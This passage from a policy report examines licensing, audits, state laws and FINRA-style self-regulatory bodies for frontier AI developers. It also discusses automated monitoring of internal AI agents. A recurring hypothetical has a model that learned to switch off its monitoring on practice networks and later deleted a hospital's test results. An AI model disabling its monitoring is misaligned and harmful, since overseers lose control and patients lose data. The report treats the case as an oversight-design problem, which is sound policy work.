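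An outside assessment supports the general direction of these figures but does not verify the percentages. METR, a non-profit that studies AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other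 companies go faster.

### Licensing the person who approves

A license based on personal competence assumes that the holder's skill largely determines the quality of the work. That assumption is reasonable for a surgeon but less so for an engineer at Anthropic, where one employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code for about five months. A programming exam would test a skill that this person rarely uses. A licensing board also couldn't usefully discipline Claude, Anthropic's AI model, because it has no career to lose.

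If the data engineer had told an AI agent to prepare the recordings cheaply, and the agent had chosen the 30-minute limit, he would have known even less about the fault, and a board would have had less reason to punish him. When an agent does the work, people mainly choose the task and decide whether to accept the result. This is an argument for licensing the person who approves the work instead of the person who nominally writes it.

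Human judgment still seems to add something. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what to do next. A separate Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An exam for approvers could test this kind of judgment, though it would need regular revision as the models improved.

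The amount of work to approve is a more immediate problem. Rai reports from the filing that in the third quarter of 2026, the average daily volume of code per Anthropic engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Volume is a poor measure of productivity, but somebody still has to review the code. Anthropic had already said in June that human review was a bottleneck. It uses Claude to check every proposed change, and estimated that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

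Humans review even less of the agents' behavior. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a human. Another Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore," a state in which no one should be signing off on a release.

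An approver can't read everything, so licensing should test whether she can judge the systems that check the work. She might insert 20 known faults into a batch of code and count how many the automated reviewer finds. If it finds only eight, she should refuse to approve the batch until people have examined it more closely. The board could also limit how much work one person may approve.

### What standard should apply to AI work?

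If a patient sued over the lost test results, Sharma would want the court to apply the malpractice standard, which defers to the customs of the profession. Choi doubts that AI work fits that standard and would reserve it for occupations that meet three conditions: the work requires subjective judgment because the science is uncertain, mistakes carry a high risk of harm, and society depends on the service. He has argued that ordinary software development meets all three.

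Choi accepts that AI will cause harm, but he is less sure about the other conditions for the malpractice standard. Disagreement among experts would count in favor of that standard, because a jury would have no agreed rule to apply. But he expects AI experts to agree more easily than software developers do, because much of model training is automatic, modelers usually pick settings that have worked before, and their systems' errors are easier to measure. Where experts can agree on a baseline, he would let juries apply the ordinary test of reasonable care. In 2024 he also thought that society did not yet depend on AI services, so discouraging some of them would do less damage than discouraging doctors.

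For the near term, Choi prefers strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm even if it took all reasonable care. He compares AI to early aviation, which an influential 1938 summary of American law treated as ultrahazardous. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, agrees with him. Strict liability would make the many-hands problem less important in court, because the patient wouldn't have to prove which of the five people had been careless. But a licensing board couldn't use it to decide whether any of them should keep working.

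Choi also disagrees with Sharma about what a license would achieve in court. He considers licensing neither necessary nor sufficient for the malpractice standard, and notes that courts have stopped giving architects and engineers the special deference that standard involves. So even if Congress licensed AI engineers, juries might still judge them by ordinary reasonable care unless the statute set a different standard. Sharma answers that a new standard of care would change little without professional institutions and a change of culture. Both want the law to pay more attention to the people who build AI systems, as Choi (2024) argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*.

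Choi's account of AI work fits the data engineer's job better than the reward designer's. The reward designer had to decide what counted as a good repair, and she may have had no proven formula to copy. Competent researchers could disagree about her speed bonus, so the malpractice standard might suit her. The approver's duties are easier to define in advance, and a jury can decide whether she read the test results before she signed without knowing the customs of AI engineering.

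## What do intermediary bodies now do to set and enforce AI safety practice?

An approver who reads every test result before she signs still depends on tests her employer designed, ran and paid for. An intermediary body can repeat those tests or set rules for them. Several bodies already do this for frontier developers, but nearly always at the developer's invitation. That will begin to change in 2028, when an Illinois law will require large developers to hire outside auditors, and in 2029, when California will bar unregistered auditors from some of this work.

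### Writing standards

Committees drawn largely from industry write most AI standards. In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private federation of national standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations that manage AI should assign responsibility, assess risks and keep records. ISO is funded by membership fees and sales of its standards, and the experts who write them are usually paid by their employers. In Europe, two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the technical standards that will support the AI Act. The Harvard law student Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that industry participants make up most of the private bodies doing this work. The best-known American framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency rather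 than an intermediary.

A standards committee doesn't need access to any model, and it has no power over a developer that ignores its standards. Those standards matter when a customer or a law refers to them. For example, a hospital could refuse to buy from a company without an ISO certificate. According to the summary of existing law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish how it approaches national and international standards and industry best practices. A developer that does little to follow them could probably comply by describing its approach honestly.

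The management standards are also very general. An inspector using ISO/IEC 42001 could have asked the developer in the hospital case whether it had a procedure for rating faults. The developer had one, and the fault was "minor" under it.

### Sharing safety information

The Frontier Model Forum lets rival developers exchange safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and its members fund it. According to Thomas, every major frontier developer except xAI was a member by April 2026. In 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities they found in frontier models.

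If the developer in the hospital case had belonged to the Forum, it could have warned the other members that a model had learned to switch off its monitoring. The other members could have checked their own training data that week. Companies that share such information directly risk breaking antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives this risk as one reason to put a third party between them.

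But the Forum learns only what its members choose to share. It has no legal authority, no compulsory membership and no government supervisor, so a member that kept quiet about a fault would probably face nothing worse than complaints. Thomas wants Congress to turn the Forum into a supervised self-regulatory organization modeled on FINRA.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, but not to other developers. They must report within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The loss of nine days of test results might count as such an incident. A warning after four odd runs on a practice network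 would have been more useful, but the law probably would not have required one.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Hadfield (2026) wants governments to know about models before anything goes wrong. In 2023 she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would have to disclose each model's size, its training data, the tests they had run and what they knew about its capabilities and risks. Only the government would see these details, and the model wouldn't have to pass any test.

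The government would enforce the register by penalizing businesses that used unregistered models, much as it penalizes employers for hiring people without permission to work. If one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that others hadn't looked for, the government could suspend the registration of similar models, and their commercial customers would have to stop using them. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". It would give the government much of the power of model approval without making every developer wait for approval.

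### Testing models

METR, the non-profit that studied Anthropic's internal data, has also tested several developers' models before release. Donors fund it, and it has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models. Other testers are businesses, such as Irregular, a security company that sells its services to developers.

An outside tester could have been quite useful in the Thursday case. By running the repair task 2,000 times instead of 200, it might have collected about 40 examples of the fault and found what they had in common. But it would have needed the developer's permission to start, and its contract might have limited what it could publish. If a developer refuses access, an outside tester can complain publicly or decline to give an opinion, but it can't delay the release.

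Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, a developer can give an outsider an early version of a model, mainly for research or evaluation, without first publishing the report that the law requires before deployment. The law's definition of "deploy" excludes this kind of sharing.

Government institutes do similar testing but are not intermediary bodies. The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded part of a government department. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A government institute can use secret information about weapons that a charity would never see. However, the British institute has no statutory power to demand a model or block its release, so it also depends on developers' cooperation.

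In June 2026, Anthropic released a framework for a proposed law that would set what outside evaluators may see and publish. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the framework, which would require developers of advanced systems to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would receive the unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report, access to its most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions.

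The evaluator would then publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's main claims and whether the redactions were appropriate. It would have to protect trade secrets and national security, but could otherwise criticize the company freely. If a developer made redactions like those Anthropic made to METR's 2026 assessment, readers would at least learn whether the evaluator thought they were reasonable.

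Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the same month that the authorities should be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that failed its tests, and compared this to aircraft regulation. He was proposing what this report calls model approval, with outside testers supplying the evidence. He did not propose licensing the people who build the models.

In September 2026 Amodei also committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company while it develops its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator might have seen the four failed runs on the Monday and asked why the company's scale rated them "minor". But she would work every day beside the people whose models she was judging, and the company could end the arrangement.

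METR's study of Anthropic gives some idea of what this kind of access can produce, although it concerned the pace of research rather than the safety of a particular release. No outsider could have made METR's estimate from published figures.

### Auditing companies

A tester examines a model's behavior, while an auditor checks whether a company has followed its rules. The two jobs overlap, but an auditor needs records and interviews more than computing power. Three state laws passed in 2026 give auditors a formal role.

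| Law | Who must act | Main requirement | Date | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Hire an independent auditor every year | From 1 January 2028 | Civil penalties |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered audit | Register with the state and follow its rules on independence | From 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and possible referral to the attorney general |
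| California SB 813 | Only auditors who want a special designation | Show expertise in assessing AI risks | State must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 | Suspension or loss of the designation |

Illinois was the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, after the state's House of Representatives passed it 110 to 0. The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later modifications (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audit duty applies only to large developers of these models, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the revenue threshold as $500 million.

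The auditor will check compliance with the Act, which requires each large developer to write a safety framework and follow it, so the framework's wording affects what counts as a breach. Suppose the developer in the hospital case had promised to explain any fault in its monitoring before releasing a model. An auditor could have compared that promise with the evaluator's note and found a breach. If the developer had promised only to rate faults by the damage they had already done, the auditor might have found no breach.

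Audits can also come too late. The hospital lost its results six weeks after the release, and an annual audit might have come several months later. Expecting an audit could still have made the executive more careful, since somebody would eventually read the same test results.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract, and there are few other large frontier developers to replace that client. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act has rules on auditors' access to information and on the publication of their results. These rules may make a lenient report harder to hide. Only the state can sue under the Act. The software reseller Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts the maximum penalty at $3 million per violation. If that is right, the maximum is 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer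 just above the threshold and far less for the biggest ones.

### Registering the auditors

California's AB 1405 will regulate the people and firms that sell AI audits, though it doesn't require anyone to buy one. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, anyone offering or conducting such an audit must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency.

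To register, an auditor supplies a business name and contact details, a list of the laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and an account of its methods. It does not have to pass an exam, but rules on competence apply after registration. A registered auditor must assign people who together have the necessary knowledge and skills, follow widely recognized standards where suitable ones exist, state what the audit could not examine, and keep its evidence for ten years.

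An auditor may accept reasonable payment from the company it audits, but it may not judge its own work or assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at that company in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not look for a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped them from taking such a job for a year after the audit. The enacted law drops that restriction, so an auditor could apply to the developer within days of finishing a favorable report.

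Anyone, including an audit firm's employees, can report misconduct to the agency. After investigating, the agency can remove an auditor from the register, but it must first give notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. For an auditor who works alone, registration comes close to a personal license without an entry test. For a firm, it is closer to a company license, because the firm's employees don't have to register. An employee responsible for a dishonest audit could leave the firm before the agency removed it and join another.

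Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards are exempt from some of the Act's requirements on reports and independence. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses accountants and can investigate under its existing powers. An accountant who approved a careless AI audit might therefore risk the license she needs for all her other work, while a machine-learning expert would risk only her own or her firm's place on the register.

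California has begun by registering AI auditors and does not require the engineers who train models to register. From 2029, an auditor who examines a frontier model's legally required controls will need a registration number and must display it in advertisements. Starting with auditors has some practical advantages, since there are far fewer of them than AI engineers and the state can define an audit more easily than AI development. But the register would not have covered the reward designer or the executive in the hospital case.

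### Certifying

Developers can already pay a private certification firm to inspect their management systems against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate if they pass. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025. The inspectors review policies and records but don't establish that a particular model is safe. A developer that refuses an inspection gets no certificate but can keep operating.

California's SB 813 creates something like a certificate for auditors. The same state agency that runs the register will designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations" after they show expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an applicant employs qualified people, manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of control by the companies it assesses. A designated organization can charge those companies market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result of the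 assessment, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy. It must report each year on its methods and relevant changes in its funding.

Developers don't have to hire any of these organizations. The main legal benefit of hiring one is in court, where an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A developer could show the jury a favorable audit and still lose the case.

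Thomas had criticized an earlier version of SB 813 because it gave AI companies no direct part in writing standards and left participation voluntary. The enacted law addresses the first criticism by requiring the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Participation by developers is still voluntary, so a company that spends little on safety can decline to take part.

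Britain has also started with the people who check AI. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*. "Assurance" here means checking whether an AI system works as its developer claims and meets relevant standards. The government planned to bring together professional bodies and other organizations to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, in preparation for a possible scheme to certify or register practitioners. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

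Under the British plan, practitioners might one day have to prove their skill to earn a credential, but they could lawfully work without it. AB 1405 requires auditors in California to register but not to pass an exam, so neither arrangement is a full personal license.

### Penalizing

Few intermediary bodies can punish a frontier developer. A certification firm can withdraw a certificate, and an evaluator can publish a critical report. These measures hurt a company that sells to cautious customers, such as hospitals and banks, more than one whose customers care mostly about price and capability.

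The commitment that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported, but a company that broke it by dismissing its auditor would not be breaking the law. President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the commitment, and in October he chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. An official without legal powers can still embarrass a company, and companies that want government contracts may prefer to avoid that.

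Penalties with legal force therefore come from the states, though Congress may add some. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the proposed FRONTIER Act. Her new version would require audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and would override only less strict state laws. Illinois could then probably keep its annual audits. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, but Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections.

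### Dean Ball's design: certification in exchange for legal protection

Two more ambitious designs would have the government license or authorize private regulators and supervise them. In Ball's voluntary version, a frontier developer could choose a private body to check whether the company met a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

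The government could authorize several of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Each would oversee whole companies instead of approving one model at a time. Ball prefers this because developers update their models almost weekly, and because a rule written for today's largest models will soon cover much smaller firms. The company would hold the certificate, and its engineers would not need personal licenses.

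The protection might prevent a hospital from suing a certified developer if a criminal used the developer's model to break into the hospital's computer systems. It would not obviously apply if the hospital used the model as intended and the model deleted nine days of test results, because no customer had misused the model.

A reasonable objection is that developers would choose whichever body had the weakest requirements, and the others would have to relax their rules to compete. Thomas describes a group penalty meant to prevent this. If one member's safety lapse led the government to withdraw a body's authorization, every member would lose its legal protection, so careful developers would avoid a body that admitted reckless ones.

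Thomas doubts that this would work for a body with few members, because each would face little pressure from the others. He expects an industry-wide body for frontier AI to have perhaps a dozen members, so three competing bodies would have about four each. The government might also hesitate to strip three careful companies of their protection because a fourth had behaved badly. He suggests a minimum number of members, which would leave room for only one or two bodies and greatly reduce competition.

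California considered a similar trade in SB 813, a bill sponsored by Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his paper. An early version would have given developers a complete defense in injury and property cases if a private body had certified the model. Legislators weakened that to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The enacted law contains neither provision. Developers therefore have less reason to seek an audit than Ball intended, and injured people keep more of their right to sue.

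### Gillian Hadfield's design: regulatory markets

Hadfield would require developers to take part in a regulatory market, in which the government decides what results it wants and licenses private companies to achieve them. Each developer must buy the services of one of these private regulators, but can choose which. The license is held by the regulator, as a company, and not by the developer. In the version that Thomas discusses, the developer also needs the private regulator's approval before releasing a model.

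For example, a government might require that a model given access to hospital computers almost never interfere with the program that records its actions, but let private regulators choose how to test this. One might run thousands of simulated repairs, while another might study the model's internal workings. Regulators with cheaper or more reliable methods would win clients, which would give them a reason to invest in better ones. Hadfield wants this private investment because the companies that build advanced models hold much of the knowledge about them.

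Thomas objects that the government would have to repeat the private regulators' work. Officials would have to design and run their own tests to know whether a private regulator's approval was reliable, and for that they would need the same scarce experts that the market was supposed to supply.

A supporter could reply that the government doesn't have to repeat every test. If a private regulator approved 50 models in a year, officials could examine five of them at random and suspend the regulator's license if the results were much worse than it had claimed. The regulator wouldn't know which five officials would pick, so it would have to be careful with all 50. This would take far fewer experts than testing every model.

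The reply is convincing for faults that show up often enough to count, such as a model that switches off its monitoring in 2% of runs. It is weaker for catastrophes. A government can't judge a private regulator by the number of engineered pandemics its clients' models cause, because even one would be too many. It would have to judge the quality of the tests instead, which would take experts who understood them about as well as the regulator did.

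## How would a government-supervised self-regulatory organization for frontier AI work?

Every frontier developer would have to join the same supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO), whereas Hadfield and Ball would let a developer choose among several private regulators. Most American SRO proposals copy FINRA, the brokers' regulator. During 2026 the idea moved from a law student's article to a plan under review in the White House, but it doesn't appear to have become a bill by December.

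### The proposal in 2026

Thomas argued for an SRO in April. He said that companies lose customers to competitors when they delay releases to test their models for longer. Anthropic had recently dropped a commitment about new releases, explaining that it made little sense to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". If every developer had to follow the same rule, none would lose business to a rival by obeying it.

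In early June, President Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call. A voluntary review is not a license for a person, a company or a model, and the administration had repeatedly said that it didn't want a licensing regime for AI, as Kahn (2026) notes in Fortune's *A FINRA for AI?*

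Later that month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). During those weeks, the government's consent worked rather like model approval, but the companies had no settled procedure for getting it.

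Companies now had a reason to want something more predictable. On 25 June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, and linked to Thomas's article. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a similar "Standards Body" in a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. The body would regulate these executives' companies, so their praise may mean that the plan is sensible or that they expect it to be mild.

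Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. According to anonymous sources in the version that Claims Journal reprinted as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet reviewed it. It was unclear which tests the regulator would run, who would fund it, or what the SEC would do.

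The White House doesn't appear to have announced a decision since then. In September, it instead hosted an event where six companies signed a voluntary commitment. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described a FINRA-style body as one of the ideas that "policymakers and pundits have floated".

Compulsory membership would need an act of Congress. After the November elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is four short of the 60 Senate votes that most contested bills need, and Trump could veto any bill that passed. The frontier-safety bills described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) would mostly give new powers to federal agencies. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model if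 there is an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Thomas has also suggested that the president could start without Congress by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The agreement would protect them from antitrust claims when they cooperated on safety. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy from companies that ignored the new body's standards.

### Members and supervisor

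Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (July 2026) is the most detailed version of the plan. Anyone who maintained a model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations would have to join the organization. Illinois uses roughly the same threshold, but its audit rule also has a revenue minimum. Thomas wants start-ups that train such models to be members so that they can vote on the rules.

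Thomas accepts that the number of operations used to train a model is a rough guide to how dangerous it is. The supervisor would therefore update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. The SRO could advise on these changes but not decide them, because its existing members might set the threshold to suit themselves. The supervisor could also name individual companies that had plainly arranged their business to avoid joining.

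Thomas would not choose the SEC as supervisor. The SEC has long experience overseeing SROs, but it lacks the technical experts and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a biological attack. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the organization that writes reliability rules for the power grid, so Kahn isn't quite right that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority over SROs.

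Thomas would build the supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing center, and separate it from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator. The center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its original choice for director because he once worked for Anthropic.

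Thomas thinks politics will influence any supervisor, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He therefore relies on the SRO's own board for independence.

### The board

Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. In April, Thomas proposed giving each company its own seat, but by July he preferred that the companies elect a smaller group, which would make it harder for one firm to push through rules that hurt its rivals. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

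A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent member. The candidate would then need separate majorities of the industry and independent members, and the supervisor could veto the appointment. Thomas wants people whom the industry respects, and he would look for judgment and political skill before scientific fame. But on a board of nine independent and seven industry members, four industry members could block anyone they considered too strict, which would give ambitious candidates a reason to avoid seeming strict.

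FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry. The public majority grew out of a scandal that began in 1994, when researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq market were avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The SEC took action against FINRA's predecessor in 1996. According to an unconfirmed report on Bureaucracy Times, a small news site, FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry members hold the majority again (*FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules*, 2026). If the report is right, FINRA, the usual model for an AI regulator, may soon lose the safeguard Thomas relies on most.

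### Rules, examinations and appeals

The SRO's technical staff would draft rules and its board would vote on them, but no rule could take effect until the supervisor approved it. Thomas worries that members would write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. He would therefore let the supervisor demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's proposal is inadequate.

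If several models switched off their monitoring on practice networks, the supervisor could give the SRO 90 days to propose a rule. The SRO might suggest that developers rate such faults by the damage they have already done, the scale that failed in the hospital case. The supervisor could reject this and forbid the release of any model with an unexplained fault in its monitoring. To discourage political meddling, Thomas would require the supervisor to stay within the SRO's subject, give reasons and consult the public, and would let courts settle disputes.

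Smaller changes could be much quicker. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. In April, Thomas proposed the same procedure for updates to AI benchmarks and testing methods.

Examiners would look at how a developer chose its data, trained its models and monitored them after release. Models would also have to pass safety tests before deployment, including models that only the developer's own staff would use. Testing these internal models would close a gap in Sharma's plan, under which the people who build them might not need a license.

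If examiners found a possible breach in the Thursday case, the developer could agree to fix the fault and repeat the tests. If it disputed the finding, it would get a formal hearing and could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. The SRO would mostly impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing. The supervisor would handle large fines and the suspension of models already on the market.

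Thomas doesn't say whether a developer could release a disputed model while its appeal was pending. This may be the most important detail for a company that has promised customers a release date. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants Congress to settle the question in advance and set fixed deadlines for the agency's review.

### Funding

An SRO could pay its engineers market salaries, which Thomas puts at roughly $1 million a year. Congress rarely lets an ordinary agency pay anything close to that, which is one of his main reasons for preferring an SRO. The money would come from a charge on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and maximum charge as a share of spending on computing.

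This arrangement would make it harder for a developer to influence the SRO by threatening to withhold fees. Running foreign models on American computers would also help fund the SRO. But payers and members would still overlap, because Google both supplies computing power and develops frontier models.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former officials and policy specialists, want a stricter separation between AI companies and their evaluators. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), they compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would use only non-industry money to define "safe". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the tests.

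Nguyen and colleagues would also put a company's funding and its promise of access to models into the same multiyear agreement, so that the company couldn't quietly withdraw either one. This seems a useful addition to any of these plans. But Nguyen and colleagues don't identify a source for the neutral funding, which would have to be large.

### Foreign and open-weight models

Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them or sit on the board. Thomas thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company help test an American model's hacking abilities. If a foreign company kept its model on its own servers, American cloud companies and resellers could not offer access to it until the SRO had certified the version for the American market.

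The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training, so that anyone can run a copy. That developer may have no reason to cooperate with an American regulator, so Thomas would put the duty on American businesses that deploy the model. The supervisor would test open-weight models at public expense and list those that passed. Businesses could use only the open-weight models on that list, and would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened a model's safeguards.

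A hospital would probably check the list before installing a Chinese model, because its lawyers would insist on it. A student could still download the same model at home, and Thomas accepts that no scheme can fully prevent this. He expects the rules to work better for businesses, which account for most use.

### Licenses for safety officers

Thomas also proposes that each developer appoint safety officers, and that officers from all the companies form a committee that could report new risks directly to the SRO's board. The SRO could require officers who approve the mandatory evaluations to hold a license, "giving them personal accountability and a portable credential".

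This would be a personal license from a supervised industry body, like a broker's registration with FINRA, so personal licensing would be one of the SRO's tools. The requirement would be far narrower than Sharma's plan. If a dozen companies each appointed four officers, only those 48 people would need the license, not the engineers who wrote the code.

In the Thursday case, a licensed officer would read about the four failed runs on Monday. If she refused to approve the evaluation, the company could ask another of its officers, but he would risk his own license if he approved it carelessly. She could also ask the committee whether other companies had seen the same fault. Having the committee gives her more support than a license alone would, because the dispute doesn't have to stay between her and her manager.

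Thomas devotes only a few sentences to the license and doesn't describe an exam, the grounds for revoking the license or any protection against dismissal. The officer would approve the evaluation, not the release. In the hospital case, an officer might have approved the "minor" rating in good faith because it followed the company's scale.

The credential may also make it less easy to change employers than it sounds. A doctor who falls out with one hospital can apply to thousands of others, but a safety officer would have perhaps a dozen possible employers, and they would all know if she had a habit of delaying releases. The SRO could help by requiring companies to tell it why an officer had left, or by hiring some of these officers itself.

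Nguyen and colleagues also want to make evaluation a profession, mainly for people who test models from outside the companies. They propose stable careers, scholarships in return for public service, and rules on conflicts of interest, but not a license. These measures are meant to make a job as an evaluator more than "a waystation to frontier company employment".

### How Google's and Hassabis's plans differ

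The three main proposals share the FINRA model but differ in how much they would require of developers.

| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone with a model above 10^26 training operations | Frontier developers, with 10^26 as a possible first test | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores |
| Supervisor | An enlarged federal testing center | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | The federal government, with no agency named |
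| Check before release | Safety tests the model must pass | At first, the developer's statement that it followed its own framework | Voluntary review at first, then tests the model must pass |
| Duties of individuals | Safety officers, possibly licensed | None specified | Companies "vetting key personnel" |

Hassabis would identify frontier models by their performance on benchmarks, which the Standards Body would update regularly. A developer that achieved the same performance with less computing power would therefore still be covered. Developers would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release, and a compulsory test could follow once the method had been shown to work. Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that he saw the practical case for this but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to the compulsory stage, for which Hassabis gives no date.

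His reference to "vetting key personnel" is the closest he comes to regulating individuals. It is one of several practices he would encourage companies to adopt, so each company would presumably vet its own staff, and an engineer who failed could apply to a competitor. However, Hassabis would let the body coordinate a slowdown among all frontier developers if the dangers became serious enough, a power that Thomas doesn't list for his SRO.

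Google's plan is the mildest in its early stages. Outside auditors would check each year whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. Kent Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, called these audits voluntary when he announced the plan. The developer could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go confidentially to the FARO, so a hospital choosing between two models could not read it. Tests of the models themselves might become compulsory later.

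Google's list of precedents includes state bar associations, some of which help license individual lawyers, but its FARO would deal only with companies. The list also includes the American Medical Association, which is a poor example because doctors don't have to join it and state boards issue their licenses.

### Would the developers control it?

An AI SRO might have only a dozen members, each rich and politically powerful, while FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy therefore considers capture a serious danger, though he supports the idea in *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece. He would have any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, which would force the SRO to show some results.

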